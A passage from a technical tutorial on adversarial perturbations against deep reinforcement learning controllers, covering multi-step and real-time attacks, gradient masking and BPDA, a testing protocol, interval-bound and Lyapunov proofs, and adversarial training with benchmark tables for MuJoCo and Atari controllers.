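| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Both attacks that plan ahead beat both single-step attacks on every task. The gap is largest on Ant and HalfCheetah, where Robust Sarsa cut the return by more than 90% but the attacks that plan ahead pushed it below zero. On HalfCheetah, the simpler learned attacker did more damage than PA-AD, so PA-AD's training cannot have found the optimum required by the proof. The worst-case returns may therefore be even lower than those measured.

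Looking ahead can make an even bigger difference for controllers trained to resist perturbations. One such Ant controller earned a return of 4,292 without an attack, 3,412 under robust Sarsa and 2,511 under the learned attacker, but −1,296 under PA-AD. A tester who had stopped at robust Sarsa would have reported that the controller kept about 80% of its return.

The next table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes for DQN controllers playing Atari games. Two of the columns show single-step attacks. One uses Huang and colleagues' loss, and the other tries to make the controller choose the action with the lowest Q-value.

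| Game | ε | No attack | Huang and colleagues' loss | Lowest Q-value | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

The learned attacker barely worked here, although it had as many training steps as PA-AD. On images, a single-step gradient attack can therefore be much stronger than a poorly trained attacker that plans ahead. PA-AD's advantage also varies. On Seaquest, adding momentum to the attack that uses Huang and colleagues' loss brought the score down to 2,337, about as low as PA-AD did. All these budgets are at most a quarter of a pixel level, so storing the images in 8 bits would erase the perturbations.

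Most tests can reasonably start with PGD and a critic attack, which need little or no training. If these attacks make the controller fail, it is not robust. If they don't, the tester should train an attacker that plans ahead before calling the controller robust.

### Delivering the attack in real time

A simulator can be paused while PGD runs, but on a moving robot the attacker has to finish within one control period, less the time the controller itself needs. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* measured the attack and controller times on a workstation with a Quadro P5000 graphics processor. The last column of the table assumes that each PGD step takes as long as one FGSM attack.

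| Controller | Time available | One FGSM attack | PGD steps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 16.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 12 |
| Pong, PPO | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 7 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.31 ms | 25 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.35 ms | 22 |

A 20-step attack would fit in the time available for both robots but for neither Pong controller. A graphics processor can run restarts in parallel, but the steps within each run must happen in sequence, so a real-time attacker may do better with many short runs than one long one. These are small networks, but the diffusion-based surgical controller in the previous section took seconds per image to attack.

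*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) classes FGSM as fast enough for real time and the Carlini-Wagner method as too slow. Estimating gradients by finite differences doesn't require access to the weights, but it is also too slow because it takes two runs of the network per input value, or 56,448 runs for an Atari controller. Xiao and colleagues proposed training a network that outputs the perturbation in a single pass. They also proposed computing a perturbation from a few frames and applying it to later ones.

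Reusing a perturbation works because successive frames are similar. Kos and Song computed a new FGSM perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it for the frames in between. This was as effective as computing a new one for every frame and took a tenth of the gradient computations.

### Universal perturbations

An attacker can also compute a single perturbation in advance and add it to every observation. In the simplest version, which *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* calls OSFW(U), the attacker records an episode, averages the gradients of the attack loss over its first k observations and takes a single signed step, which is FGSM applied to the average loss.

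A second method, UAP-S, keeps only the recorded observations where the controller strongly prefers some actions to others. It goes through them in turn, and whenever the current perturbation doesn't change the action, it adds the smallest extra perturbation that does and clips the result to the budget. It stops when the perturbation changes the action on 95% of the observations or after a maximum number of rounds.

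For the Pong DQN, computing the perturbation took 36 seconds with UAP-S and 5 seconds with OSFW(U). Adding it to an observation took 0.027 milliseconds, about a fiftieth of the time FGSM took. An earlier method by Xiao and colleagues spent over five seconds computing its perturbation during the episode, so the controller had made about 100 decisions on average before the attack could begin.

This saving makes UAP-S somewhat weaker than FGSM. In tests on three Atari games with three training algorithms, FGSM was the most effective attack overall. UAP-S was second in almost every case and cut the return by more than half at ε = 0.004 or above. At ε = 0.01, every attack ruined every controller except the PPO controller for Freeway. On Walker2d, UAP-S did more damage than FGSM at ε = 0.12 or above, but both attacks used the critic's state value, which is a poor guide to the action.

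Atari episodes closely resemble one another, which makes it easier for a fixed perturbation to work throughout an episode. On a classifier of varied photographs, OSFW(U) changed the classification of at most 30% of images, compared with 78% for the method UAP-S is based on. A controller that moves through changing scenes may likewise be harder to attack with a perturbation computed from one recording. A tester who has time to compute a new perturbation at each step should do so, and should also use universal perturbations to learn what an attacker with little computing power could achieve.

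### Stacked frames

When a controller receives a stack of recent frames, FGSM and PGD normally perturb the whole stack at each decision, including frames the controller has already stored. An attacker who can alter stored frames could replace the observations outright, so *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* rules out such attacks as unrealistic.

To model an attacker who controls only the camera, the tester can store the frames already delivered, with their perturbations, and let PGD change only the newest one. With four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, PGD can then change 7,056 values at each decision instead of 28,224. If the gradient is spread evenly over the frames, one signed step on the newest frame has a quarter of the immediate effect of a step on all four. The older frames still carry the perturbations the attacker chose for earlier decisions.

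A good attack would also account for the newest frame's effect on the next three decisions, which greedy PGD does not. The decision problem described above can include this effect if the attacker's state contains the whole stack of delivered frames. The same applies to a controller with recurrent memory.

Universal perturbations reduce the problem but do not always remove it. UAP-S uses a different pattern for each position in the stack. In the published tests, each decision used four new frames, so each frame occupied only one position. In the more common rolling stack, a frame moves from newest to oldest over four decisions, and UAP-S would have to change the frame's perturbation each time. A variant called UAP-O uses the same pattern in every position and works with either kind of stack. It took 138 seconds to compute for the Pong DQN and was somewhat weaker than UAP-S in most tests.

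Comparing a frame's perturbed pixel values before and after it moves to its next position in the stack can reveal accidental rewriting, because the values should be identical.

### A test protocol

The following procedure gives results that others can interpret and repeat:

1. Define a failure before running any attack, such as a fall or a collision.
2. Choose a list of seeds, the numbers that fix the simulator's random events, and use it for every condition.
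3. Run the controller without an attack, then through the attack program with ε = 0. The two sets of returns should match.
4. Run random noise and each attack at several values of ε, from one with almost no effect to the largest that is realistic.
5. Pick the strongest attack at each ε and run it again on new seeds.
6. Report the mean return, its uncertainty and the failure rate for each condition, with all the attack settings.

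Using the same seeds for every attack gives them all the same starting states, so an easy set of starts cannot make one attack look weaker. The attack needs its own random-number generator, because drawing noise from the simulator's generator would change later random events in the episode. Matching seeds helps less as the episode goes on, since different actions lead to different states.

The noise baseline separates sensitivity to any disturbance from weaknesses that only an attacker would find. Its description should include the noise distribution, because uniform noise between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square size of 0.58ε, compared with ε for noise that moves every reading to one of those limits. For what appears to be the same Hopper controller at ε = 0.075, Zhang and colleagues reported a return of 2,915 under random noise in 2020 and 2,101 in 2021. The gap is probably too large to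 be chance, but a difference in how they applied the noise could explain it.

The number of episodes needed depends on how much the returns vary. In the 2021 test, returns under random noise had a standard deviation of 793, so an average over 50 episodes has a 95% confidence interval of about ±220. Narrowing it to ±100 would take about 240 episodes.

Choosing the strongest of many attacks and measuring its damage on the same episodes also exaggerates the damage. Suppose a tester tries 100 equally strong attackers on this controller, with 50 independent episodes each. The lowest of the 100 averages will typically be about 280 below the true return by chance. Zhang and colleagues' strongest-attack results come from hundreds of attackers per controller, so retesting the strongest one on new seeds matters here.

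The mean return can hide rare disasters. A walking robot that always earns 2,000 has the same mean return as one that earns 4,000 in half its episodes and falls at once in the others, but an engineer would treat them very differently. Estimating a failure rate also takes many episodes. By the same calculation as for the surgical trials, no failures in 50 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, and no failures in 1,000 with up to about 0.4%.

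The computing time is usually manageable for small controllers. With 20 PGD steps and five restarts, an episode of 1,000 decisions needs 100,000 gradient computations. At the speed measured for Walker2d, that takes 31 seconds, or 26 minutes for 50 episodes at one value of ε.

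## Telling a robust controller from a failed attack

A successful attack proves that a controller has a weakness, because anyone can reproduce the failure by giving it the perturbed observation. A failed attack proves much less, because it gives only an upper bound on the controller's worst-case return. If PGD lowers the return from 3,200 to 3,000, the worst-case return is at most 3,000, but a better attack might lower the return to 300. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry for defences, where an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack succeeds.

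When an attack fails, random testing can't establish that the controller is robust, because it can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Attacks often fail because of gradient masking, where harmful perturbations exist but the gradients don't help the attacker find them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine image-classifier defences from a 2018 conference that were said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and attacks adapted to them broke six completely and one partially. This evidence comes from classifiers, but the causes of gradient masking also occur in controllers.

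### Why gradients fail

If an attack leaves many or all input values unchanged, rounding in a saturated softmax or tanh may have wiped out the gradient. Earlier sections described this problem and how to avoid it by attacking the values before the softmax or tanh.

Rounding and other non-differentiable preprocessing can make an attack fail even when the controller is not robust. Suppose the controller μ(s) = tanh(2s) first rounds its reading to the nearest 0.1. At s = 0.33 it acts on 0.3 and outputs 0.537. With ε = 0.04, an attacker can raise the reading to 0.37, which rounds to 0.4 and changes the output to 0.664. PGD misses this change and stays where it started, because the gradient of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere.

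Athalye and colleagues solve this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The program rounds as usual when it computes the action, but treats the rounded value as equal to the original when it computes the gradient. In the example, the gradient is then positive, and one signed step takes the reading to 0.37. The approximation belongs only in the backward pass. If the program also skipped the rounding in the forward pass, a reading of 0.34 would seem to change the action, although the real controller would round it back to 0.3. Athalye's group found that using the approximation in both passes made their attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

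Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. An attack designed by the defence's inventors left a classifier with 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and BPDA reduced this to 0%. BPDA also works on JPEG compression, the defence in the surgical-robot trials, so a tester could use it to repeat them.

Many controllers sample their actions, and this randomness can make an attack fail. If sampling is the last step, the tester can avoid it by computing the attack loss from the action probabilities or the mean action. Randomness inside the network or in the preprocessing, such as added noise, is harder to avoid because each run gives a different gradient. A sign of this is that PGD gives different perturbations when rerun from the same starting point.

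An attacker can fix this by averaging the gradient over several random draws before taking its sign. Suppose the true gradient for one input is 0.2 and the randomness adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the correct sign 58% of the time, the average of 10 draws 74%, and the average of 100 draws 98%. Athalye and colleagues used 10 draws per step against a defence that switches off units at random. Its inventors had tested it with only one gradient step. The averaged attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

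The tester also needs to resample the defence's randomness at each step of the attack. Another defence resized and padded images at random, and its inventors tested it against an attack that used a small fixed set of random patterns. The classifier kept 32.8% accuracy because the perturbations worked only for those patterns. An attack that averaged over the full range of patterns reduced accuracy to 0%.

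Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep fresh random draws secret, provided the attacker knows their distribution. They also recommend running the attack with the randomness fixed, because if it still fails, randomness is not the reason.

A filter between the sensor and the controller is part of the system under attack, but some attacks leave it out of the gradient. The RoAd-RL benchmark, for example, tested its smoothing filters against attacks computed from the controller alone. If a filter averages the last three observations, an ε-sized change to one observation moves the controller's input by only ε/3. Changes that alternate in direction mostly cancel, but three in a row in the same direction move the input by the full ε. An attack that accounts for the filter therefore has to choose its perturbations over several steps.

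If a detector replaces suspicious observations, the attack loss needs a penalty for triggering it. Otherwise PGD may find a perturbation that would change the action but never reaches the controller.

Filters that reconstruct an image through many network passes can make gradients vanish or grow without limit. The PixelDefend paper, which proposed such a filter for classifiers, dismissed attacks through the whole system as impractical for this reason and claimed 46% accuracy at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9% by using BPDA to bypass the long gradient computation. Diffusion-based defences for controllers also reconstruct the observation in many passes, so a PGD result on one of them means little unless the tester explains how they computed the gradient through the defence.

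A PGD attack can fail because it takes too few steps. The attack loss may still be rising when PGD stops, or the steps may be too short to cross the box of allowed perturbations. More steps fix this only if the gradient is useful; they may not help if it is zero or points the wrong way.

### Checks for a failed attack

Most of the checks in the table come from the five warning signs in Athalye et al. and the longer checklist in Carlini et al. Neither list includes counting zero gradients, but doing so is quick and directly detects several of the faults above.

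| Check | Sign that the attack has failed | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Raise ε until the box covers the whole valid range | Performance doesn't collapse | Check whether the controller uses its input at all |
| Run FGSM on the same observations | FGSM reaches a higher attack loss than PGD | Smaller steps, more steps and restarts |
| Try at least 10,000 random perturbations per observation | Random search changes actions that PGD could not | BPDA or another attack loss |
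| Transfer perturbations from a substitute controller | They do more harm than the white-box attack | Start PGD from the transferred perturbation |
| Double the steps, then the restarts | The attack keeps improving | Keep doubling until it stops |
| Count the exact zeros in the gradient | Many entries are zero | Attack the values before saturation, or use BPDA |
| Attack a similar undefended controller | The attack fails there too | Look for an error in the attack program |

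These checks need adjusting for controllers. A classifier's accuracy should fall to zero when the attacker can choose any image, but there is no fixed value that every controller's return should fall to, since an easy task may give a good return for almost any action. The tester can find a reference point by feeding the controller observations from unrelated moments of other episodes. An attack with an unlimited budget should lower the return at least as much as these observations do. If the unrelated observations don't lower the return either, the controller may be ignoring its input, as the PPO controller on RoAd-RL's Highway task may have done.

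Comparing returns can also give a false alarm, because FGSM sometimes lowers a controller's return more than PGD even when PGD reaches the higher attack loss. The tester should therefore record clean observations, run both attacks on each and compare the attack losses. If PGD reaches a higher loss on the recorded observations but lowers the return less in the episode, the gradient is probably fine and the loss is a poor measure of harm.

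An attack's average success rate can also hide its failures. Suppose PGD changes the action on 60% of the recorded observations and random search on 40%. If random search succeeded on some observations where PGD failed, PGD missed effective perturbations despite its higher average. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks on each example separately and counting an example as robust only if every attack fails on it.

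Using several attacks helps only if they differ, so running the basic iterative method alongside PGD adds little. An attack that needs only the chosen action, such as the Boundary Attack, is a better complement to PGD on a DQN because saturated outputs cannot block it. It starts from an observation that already changes the action and gradually moves it closer to the clean observation. But randomized systems often defeat gradient-free attacks, so these attacks cannot replace averaging the gradients.

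Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could pass every check, and the classifiers that Mądry's group trained, among the most robust of their time, did not pass them all. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a less mechanical approach. Each published defence was re-evaluated by first searching its paper for reasons it might still be vulnerable, then building an attack for that defence. The 2020 paper adds that some version of a technique may still improve robustness even if its evaluation was flawed.

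### Does reinforcement learning itself make networks robust?

Zou, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026) that networks trained by reinforcement learning resisted PGD far better than networks trained with ordinary supervised learning. If this were real robustness, many controllers would have it without special training.

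Zou and colleagues did not test controllers, however. They trained image classifiers with a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The network picked a label, received a reward of 1 if the label was correct and 0 otherwise, and then moved on to an unrelated image. During training, it picked labels at random half the time. The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Attack | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
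|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, L2 budget of 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, L-infinity budget of 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| PGD, L-infinity budget of 16/255 | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| Perturbations transferred from the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| AutoAttack, including Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |

The large advantage appears only under the L2 version of PGD. The transferred perturbations reduced the second network's accuracy to 8.3%, while PGD with access to that network's gradients reduced it only to 55.8%. An attack without the target's gradients should not do better than one with them, so this result is a clear sign of gradient masking.

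Comparing the budgets reveals the same fault. Each photograph has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes each value by at most 16/255 has an L2 length of at most 3.48. An L2 attacker with a budget of 3.5 can use every such perturbation. Yet L2 PGD with that budget left the network 65.5% accurate, while L-infinity PGD reduced accuracy to 4.2%. The L2 attack therefore missed harmful perturbations on at least 61% of the images. On the supervised network, it left 14.3% accuracy, although the true accuracy under this budget is at most 0.3%.

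Zou and colleagues traced the effect to two properties of the gradients. During the attack, the gradient had a length of about 0.1 for the network trained by reinforcement learning and 0.6 for the supervised one. The reinforcement-learning network's successive gradients also pointed in inconsistent directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, compared with 0.8 for the supervised network. A value of 1 means that two gradients point the same way, and a negative value means that they partly oppose each other.

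The unstable directions are the more convincing explanation, because L2 PGD divides the gradient by its length, so a short gradient doesn't shorten the step. But opposing gradients can also result from overly long steps that jump back and forth over a maximum. The L2 tests used only one step size, 0.3, so they can't show whether the steps were too long or the loss surface is hard to climb at any step size.

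Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes harmful perturbations harder to find without removing them. They regard this as a useful layer of defence because it stops an attacker who uses standard PGD. The protection is weak, however, because an attacker can transfer perturbations from a supervised substitute, which took them about 20 minutes to train on one graphics processor. When they combined reinforcement learning with training on perturbed images, accuracy under L-infinity PGD at 8/255 was 38.5%, compared with 25.1% for supervised training on perturbed images. This gain also appeared under AutoAttack and transferred perturbations, so it is better evidence of real robustness. But on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, the supervised version did slightly better under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

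Results on actual controllers give no reason to expect an undefended controller to resist PGD. Four steps of PGD were enough to ruin the performance of the undefended DQN controllers that Fischer and colleagues tested. A controller can keep a high return under one version of PGD and lose it under another, so testers should try at least two norms and a transferred attack before concluding that the training method made the controller robust.

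### Perturbations outside the box

Even a perfect search of the L-infinity box leaves changes outside it untested. Rotating an 84-by-84-pixel image by three degrees shifts the content near its edges by about two pixels. A person would barely notice, but a pixel at the border of a bright object can change by more than 200 levels. Carlini and colleagues note that a model can be robust to bounded perturbations without being robust to more realistic changes, but if it fails on the bounded ones, it will almost certainly fail on the realistic ones too.

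Training a controller against small perturbations can also make it sensitive to a different kind of perturbation. Korkmaz compared ordinary Atari controllers with ones trained to resist small perturbations using Zhang and colleagues' method. For each controller, Korkmaz computed the smallest perturbation that changed its action and split it into fine patterns and coarse ones, which change slowly across the image. The perturbations for the specially trained controllers contained more coarse patterns. A tester who used only fine, grainy noise could miss this sensitivity.

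Korkmaz also set one pixel at a time to zero, which is usually a much larger change than 1/255. If the controller then chose a different action, Korkmaz recorded how much lower that action's Q-value was than the original action's, using the Q-values for the unaltered image. In Pong, the ordinary controller's sensitivity was spread out as if about 2,500 of the 7,056 pixels mattered equally, compared with about four for the specially trained controller. These figures follow from Korkmaz's measure of concentration, which ignores the total size of the drops in Q-value, so they don't show which controller was more vulnerable overall. They suggest that the specially trained controller had a few weak points that a test allowing only a tiny change to each pixel might not reveal.

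In SHIFT, the attack that generates false images with a diffusion model, Sun and colleagues replace the limit on each pixel with two criteria: the false image should be close to one the environment could really produce, and it should fit the controller's recent observations. One version, SHIFT-O, stays close to the real sequence of images but removes something important, such as a pedestrian on a crossing. The other, SHIFT-I, shows a consistent but false sequence of events over many steps, for example one in which the car has already passed the crossing. SHIFT-I can drift far from the truth, so it is easier to expose with a second source of information about the car's position.

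A failure under SHIFT is weaker evidence of a flawed controller than a failure under PGD. If a PGD perturbation leaves the pedestrian visible, a better controller could still brake. If SHIFT produces a perfectly realistic image of an empty crossing, driving on is the right response to that image, and no controller that sees only the image could tell that a pedestrian is there. More robust weights cannot fix this, but a separate sensor, such as radar, might. Real SHIFT images are not perfect, so some failures may still reflect weaknesses in the controller or its detector.

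### Proving that an action cannot change

A proof gives a lower bound on robustness, while an attack gives an upper bound. One simple proof method, interval bounds, replaces each input with the range of values it can take and then computes a range for every later value in the network.

Suppose a controller has two readings, s₁ = 0.5 and s₂ = 0.2, and keeps its current action as long as

m = max(0, s₁ + s₂) − max(0, s₁ − s₂)

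is positive. With ε = 0.09, s₁ lies between 0.41 and 0.59 and s₂ between 0.11 and 0.29. The first term is then between 0.52 and 0.88, and the second between 0.12 and 0.48. The smallest possible difference is at least 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04, so no allowed perturbation can change the action.

At ε = 0.1 the same calculation gives a lower bound of exactly 0, so the proof fails, even though the true minimum of m is still 0.2. The bound is too low because the method combines the smallest first term with the largest second term, which can't occur together, since the first needs a low s₁ and the second a high one. A perturbation can change the action only when ε exceeds 0.2, where PGD can find one that makes m negative. Between 0.1 and 0.2, the proof fails and no attack can succeed. A tester who reports both values of ε shows how wide a range remains unresolved.

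These errors grow from layer to layer, so interval bounds are often useless for networks not trained for them. Fischer and colleagues included the bounds in a controller's training loss and obtained robustness proofs on Atari games for pixel changes of one intensity level. The controller's scores were comparable to those of an ordinary DQN.

Nie and colleagues instead build the guarantee into the network. Each unit adds an offset to each of its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts the results and computes a weighted sum with fixed weights (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), where i is the position in the sorted list and ρ is between 0 and 1. If no input changes by more than ε, neither does any sorted value. The weights add up to less than 1, so the unit's output can't change by more than ε either, and the same is true of the whole network. The score margin described in the section on discrete actions is therefore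 enough to prove an action safe, without a separate calculation for each layer.

Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs of this kind cover only the inputs they were computed for. A controller can partly avoid this limit by checking its margin during operation. It receives only the perturbed observation s′, but if the attacker stayed within the budget, the clean observation s lies within ε of s′. A proof that the action is constant throughout the box around s′ therefore guarantees that the controller takes the same action it would have taken on s.

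A proof that small perturbations never change the controller's action cannot succeed for every input. Any controller that uses its observation to choose between actions has inputs near the boundary between them, where a tiny change switches the action. In those states, the tester needs to know whether the wrong action does lasting harm.

### Using PGD to help prove stability

For some control tasks, a Lyapunov function can answer that question. It assigns each state a number V(x) that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the controller lowers V at every step throughout a region {x : V(x) ≤ c}, the system can't leave the region and, for ordinary continuous dynamics, it approaches the target. With x⁺ for the state after one step, the condition is

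V(x⁺) − V(x) < 0 for every x in the region except the target.

PGD can search for violations by maximizing V(x⁺) − V(x), where x is the current state and x⁺ is the next one. It changes the true state rather than the controller's observation, and the box contains the states to check. Suppose the controller and the physics together give x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5x³, and V(x) = x². The system moves closer to 0 when |x| is below 1 and farther away when |x| is above 1. If the box runs from −1.2 to 1.2, the largest violation is 0.70, at either end.

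PGD doesn't always find the violation. The left-hand side also has a local maximum of zero at the target. With small steps, PGD climbs to that harmless point from any start within 0.73 of the target, which includes 61% of uniform random starts. With ten starts, the chance that all ten miss the violation is about 0.7%.

If the tester shrinks the region to |x| ≤ 0.9, no violations remain, but PGD's failure to find one does not prove this. A verifier can prove it with interval bounds. For x between 0.5 and 0.6, the next state is at most 0.408, so V is at least 0.25 before the step and at most 0.17 after it, which proves the condition for the whole interval. Over the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, the bounds are too loose, so the verifier splits the range into smaller pieces and checks each one. States very close to the target need a separate argument because both values of V approach zero there.

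In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) used PGD to find states that violated the Lyapunov condition, trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together on those states, and ran the verifier after training. PGD is much faster than a full proof, so it suits repeated use during training, and the verifier catches any violation that PGD missed.

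The resulting proof is only as reliable as its model of the physics. It covers false observations only if the tester lets the controller act on x + η and requires the condition to hold for every allowed η. A constant error can then keep the system away from its target, as in the previous section, where it kept the cart 0.1 from its goal. In that case the tester can prove at most that the system reaches a neighbourhood of the target and stays there.

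## Training controllers on perturbed observations

Adversarial training uses PGD to find observations on which a controller fails, then trains the controller on them. It attacks the current network, adjusts the weights to do better on the perturbed inputs, and repeats. The method has made image classifiers much more robust, but its simplest form often makes a controller perform much worse.

### The min-max objective

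Mądry and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training as

min_θ E[ max_{s′ ∈ B(s)} L(f_θ(s′), y) ]

where E is the average over the training examples and y is the correct output. The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation of each input for fixed weights, which is what PGD attempts. The outer problem is to find weights θ that make the average of these worst losses small. Each round of training has three steps:

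1. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each input from a random start.
2. Treat the perturbed inputs as ordinary data and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
3. Adjust the weights by one ordinary training step.

The four-input cart controller from the section on FGSM illustrates one round of this training. With ε = 0.12, the attack changed the observation to (0.08, −0.22, −0.07, 0.18), which lowered the score to −0.05 and made the controller push left. The outer step raises the score by adding this perturbed observation, multiplied by a step size of 0.6, to the weights. This changes them from (0.5, 1, 2, 1.5) to about (0.55, 0.87, 1.96, 1.61). The weights are all still positive, so the worst perturbation is the same as before, but the score under it is now 0.005. The controller therefore pushes right for every observation in the box.

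Step 2 treats the worst perturbation as fixed, although it can change when the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner maximization is solved exactly. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD is not exact, but Mądry's group found that the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training. They also found that small networks trained against PGD ended up assigning every image to the same class, although they could learn to classify unperturbed images.

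### Why training on FGSM examples can fail

Training can only correct the failures that the inner attack finds. In the two-reading example from the section on PGD, FGSM lands on a corner where the attack loss is −1, while two other corners have a loss of 3. Training a network on the FGSM point alone is unlikely to change its behaviour much at those two corners.

Training on FGSM examples can also make the problem worse. A network can reduce its loss on these examples by becoming robust, or by curving the loss surface near the clean input so that the gradient points to a harmless corner of the allowed perturbation set. The second is called gradient masking, and PGD can get around it by recomputing the gradient as it moves. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε overfitted to this narrow set of perturbations, did poorly on clean images and had no robustness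 to PGD. With a small ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, so FGSM is a reasonable choice for training.

### What changes when the network is a controller

Unlike a classifier trained on a fixed set of images, a controller gathers its own training data, so an attack during training changes its actions and therefore the states it visits. If the attack makes a walking robot fall within a second, the robot never collects data on steady walking. The attack also has no correct label to work from, and early in training the controller's own preferred action is a poor substitute.

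Fischer and colleagues note that attacks during training can stop a DQN from learning altogether. They instead train two networks. A Q-network learns as usual from clean observations, while a second network, the student, learns to choose the Q-network's highest-valued action even when PGD has perturbed the observation. The student plays the game and collects the training data. In Boxing, the student's average score was 93.3 without an attack and 70.3 under four steps of PGD, an attack that had ruined the ordinary DQN's performance. But in Bank Heist, the student scored only 112.7 without an attack, about half the ordinary DQN's score.

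Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler approach, which was to attack the controller during training and let the usual algorithm learn from the results. With PPO, this failed on all three robots. Compared with ordinary training, attacking half of the training steps reduced the clean return from 3,168 to 174 on Hopper and from 4,620 to −11 on Walker2d. The attack they used, which minimises the critic's state value, barely affects a Walker2d controller that has already been trained normally, but it can still prevent a new one from learning.

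The results for DDPG were less extreme. Controllers trained with attacks on half of the steps had a lower worst return than ordinarily trained controllers on three of five tasks and a slightly higher one on the other two. The paper lists identical clean returns and standard deviations for both sets of controllers on all five tasks, which is probably a copying error. The effect of this training on clean performance is therefore unknown.

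### Penalising the change in action

Zhang and colleagues' alternative does not interfere with data collection:

1. Run the controller on clean observations and record what happens.
2. For each recorded observation s, search the allowed set B(s) for the perturbation that changes the action most.
3. Multiply this change by a weight κ and add it to the algorithm's usual training loss.
4. Update the weights and repeat.

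The bound on lost return described in the section on whole episodes is the reason for the penalty. The penalty depends on the type of controller.

| Algorithm | Penalty for one observation | Inner solver |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | ½ max (μ(s′) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s′) − μ(s)) | noisy PGD or a convex bound |
| DDPG | √(2/π) · max ‖μ(s′) − μ(s)‖ / σ | noisy PGD or a convex bound |
| DQN | the larger of −c and max [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, b)] | PGD or a convex bound |

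Each maximum is over the allowed observations s′. For DDPG, σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to the action in the theory. In training, 1/σ only rescales the penalty. For a DQN, b is the preferred action on the clean observation, a is any other action, and c is a small positive constant. Once the Q-value of b exceeds that of every other action by more than c throughout the box, the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects the weights.

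The PPO and DDPG penalties have a zero gradient at the clean observation, so the search needs the Langevin noise described in the section on continuous actions. Noisy PGD may still miss the worst perturbation, which would make the computed penalty too small.

A convex bound can overestimate the true maximum rather than underestimate it. It replaces each nonlinear unit with simpler limits on its output. For example, if the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, its output cannot exceed ¾(z + 1). Carrying these limits through the network gives an upper bound on the true maximum, so training that lowers the bound also limits the maximum. However, the bound may be loose, in which case training penalises changes that no perturbation can cause.

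Both solvers are fast enough to use with small controllers. Computing the bound takes a few times as long as an ordinary forward pass. Ten steps of noisy PGD make training less than ten times slower, because the simulator often takes up most of the training time.

### Returns with and without an attack

The table gives each controller's clean return and its lowest return under Zhang and colleagues' five attacks. The attack budgets are the same as in their earlier tests.

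| Controller and task | Ordinary training | Attack at every training step | Penalty, noisy PGD | Penalty, convex bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3,168; 734 | 6; 4 | 3,523; 1,403 | 3,704; 1,224 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,620; 914 | −113; −115 | 4,912; 2,468 | 4,487; 2,076 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271; 884 | 141; 113 | 6,624; 6,074 | 6,401; 4,690 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1,487; 142 | 1,082; −52 | 2,186; 2,007 | 2,254; 1,820 |
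| DDPG, Hopper | 3,302; 606 | 973; 24 | 3,068; 1,609 | 3,128; 1,202 |
| DDPG, Inverted Pendulum | 1,000; 92 | 1,000; 82 | 1,000; 423 | 1,000; 1,000 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −4.4; −27.9 | −5.7; −27.4 | −5.4; −12.1 | −5.2; −12.4 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 1,870; 790 | 462; 302 | 3,318; 1,210 | 4,540; 1,986 |

The penalty raised the worst return in every case. It helped most on Humanoid, where the controller trained with noisy PGD kept 92% of its return under the strongest attack. The PPO Hopper controller trained the same way kept only 40%. Noisy PGD gave a higher worst return than the convex bound in six of the eight cases, although it provides no guarantee. Luck in training is unlikely to explain the gain, because Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 controllers for each PPO setting, and most of those trained with the penalty had higher worst returns than the ordinary ones.

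The convex bound did better on Atari games. The next table gives average scores without an attack and under a 10-step PGD attack at ε = 1/255.

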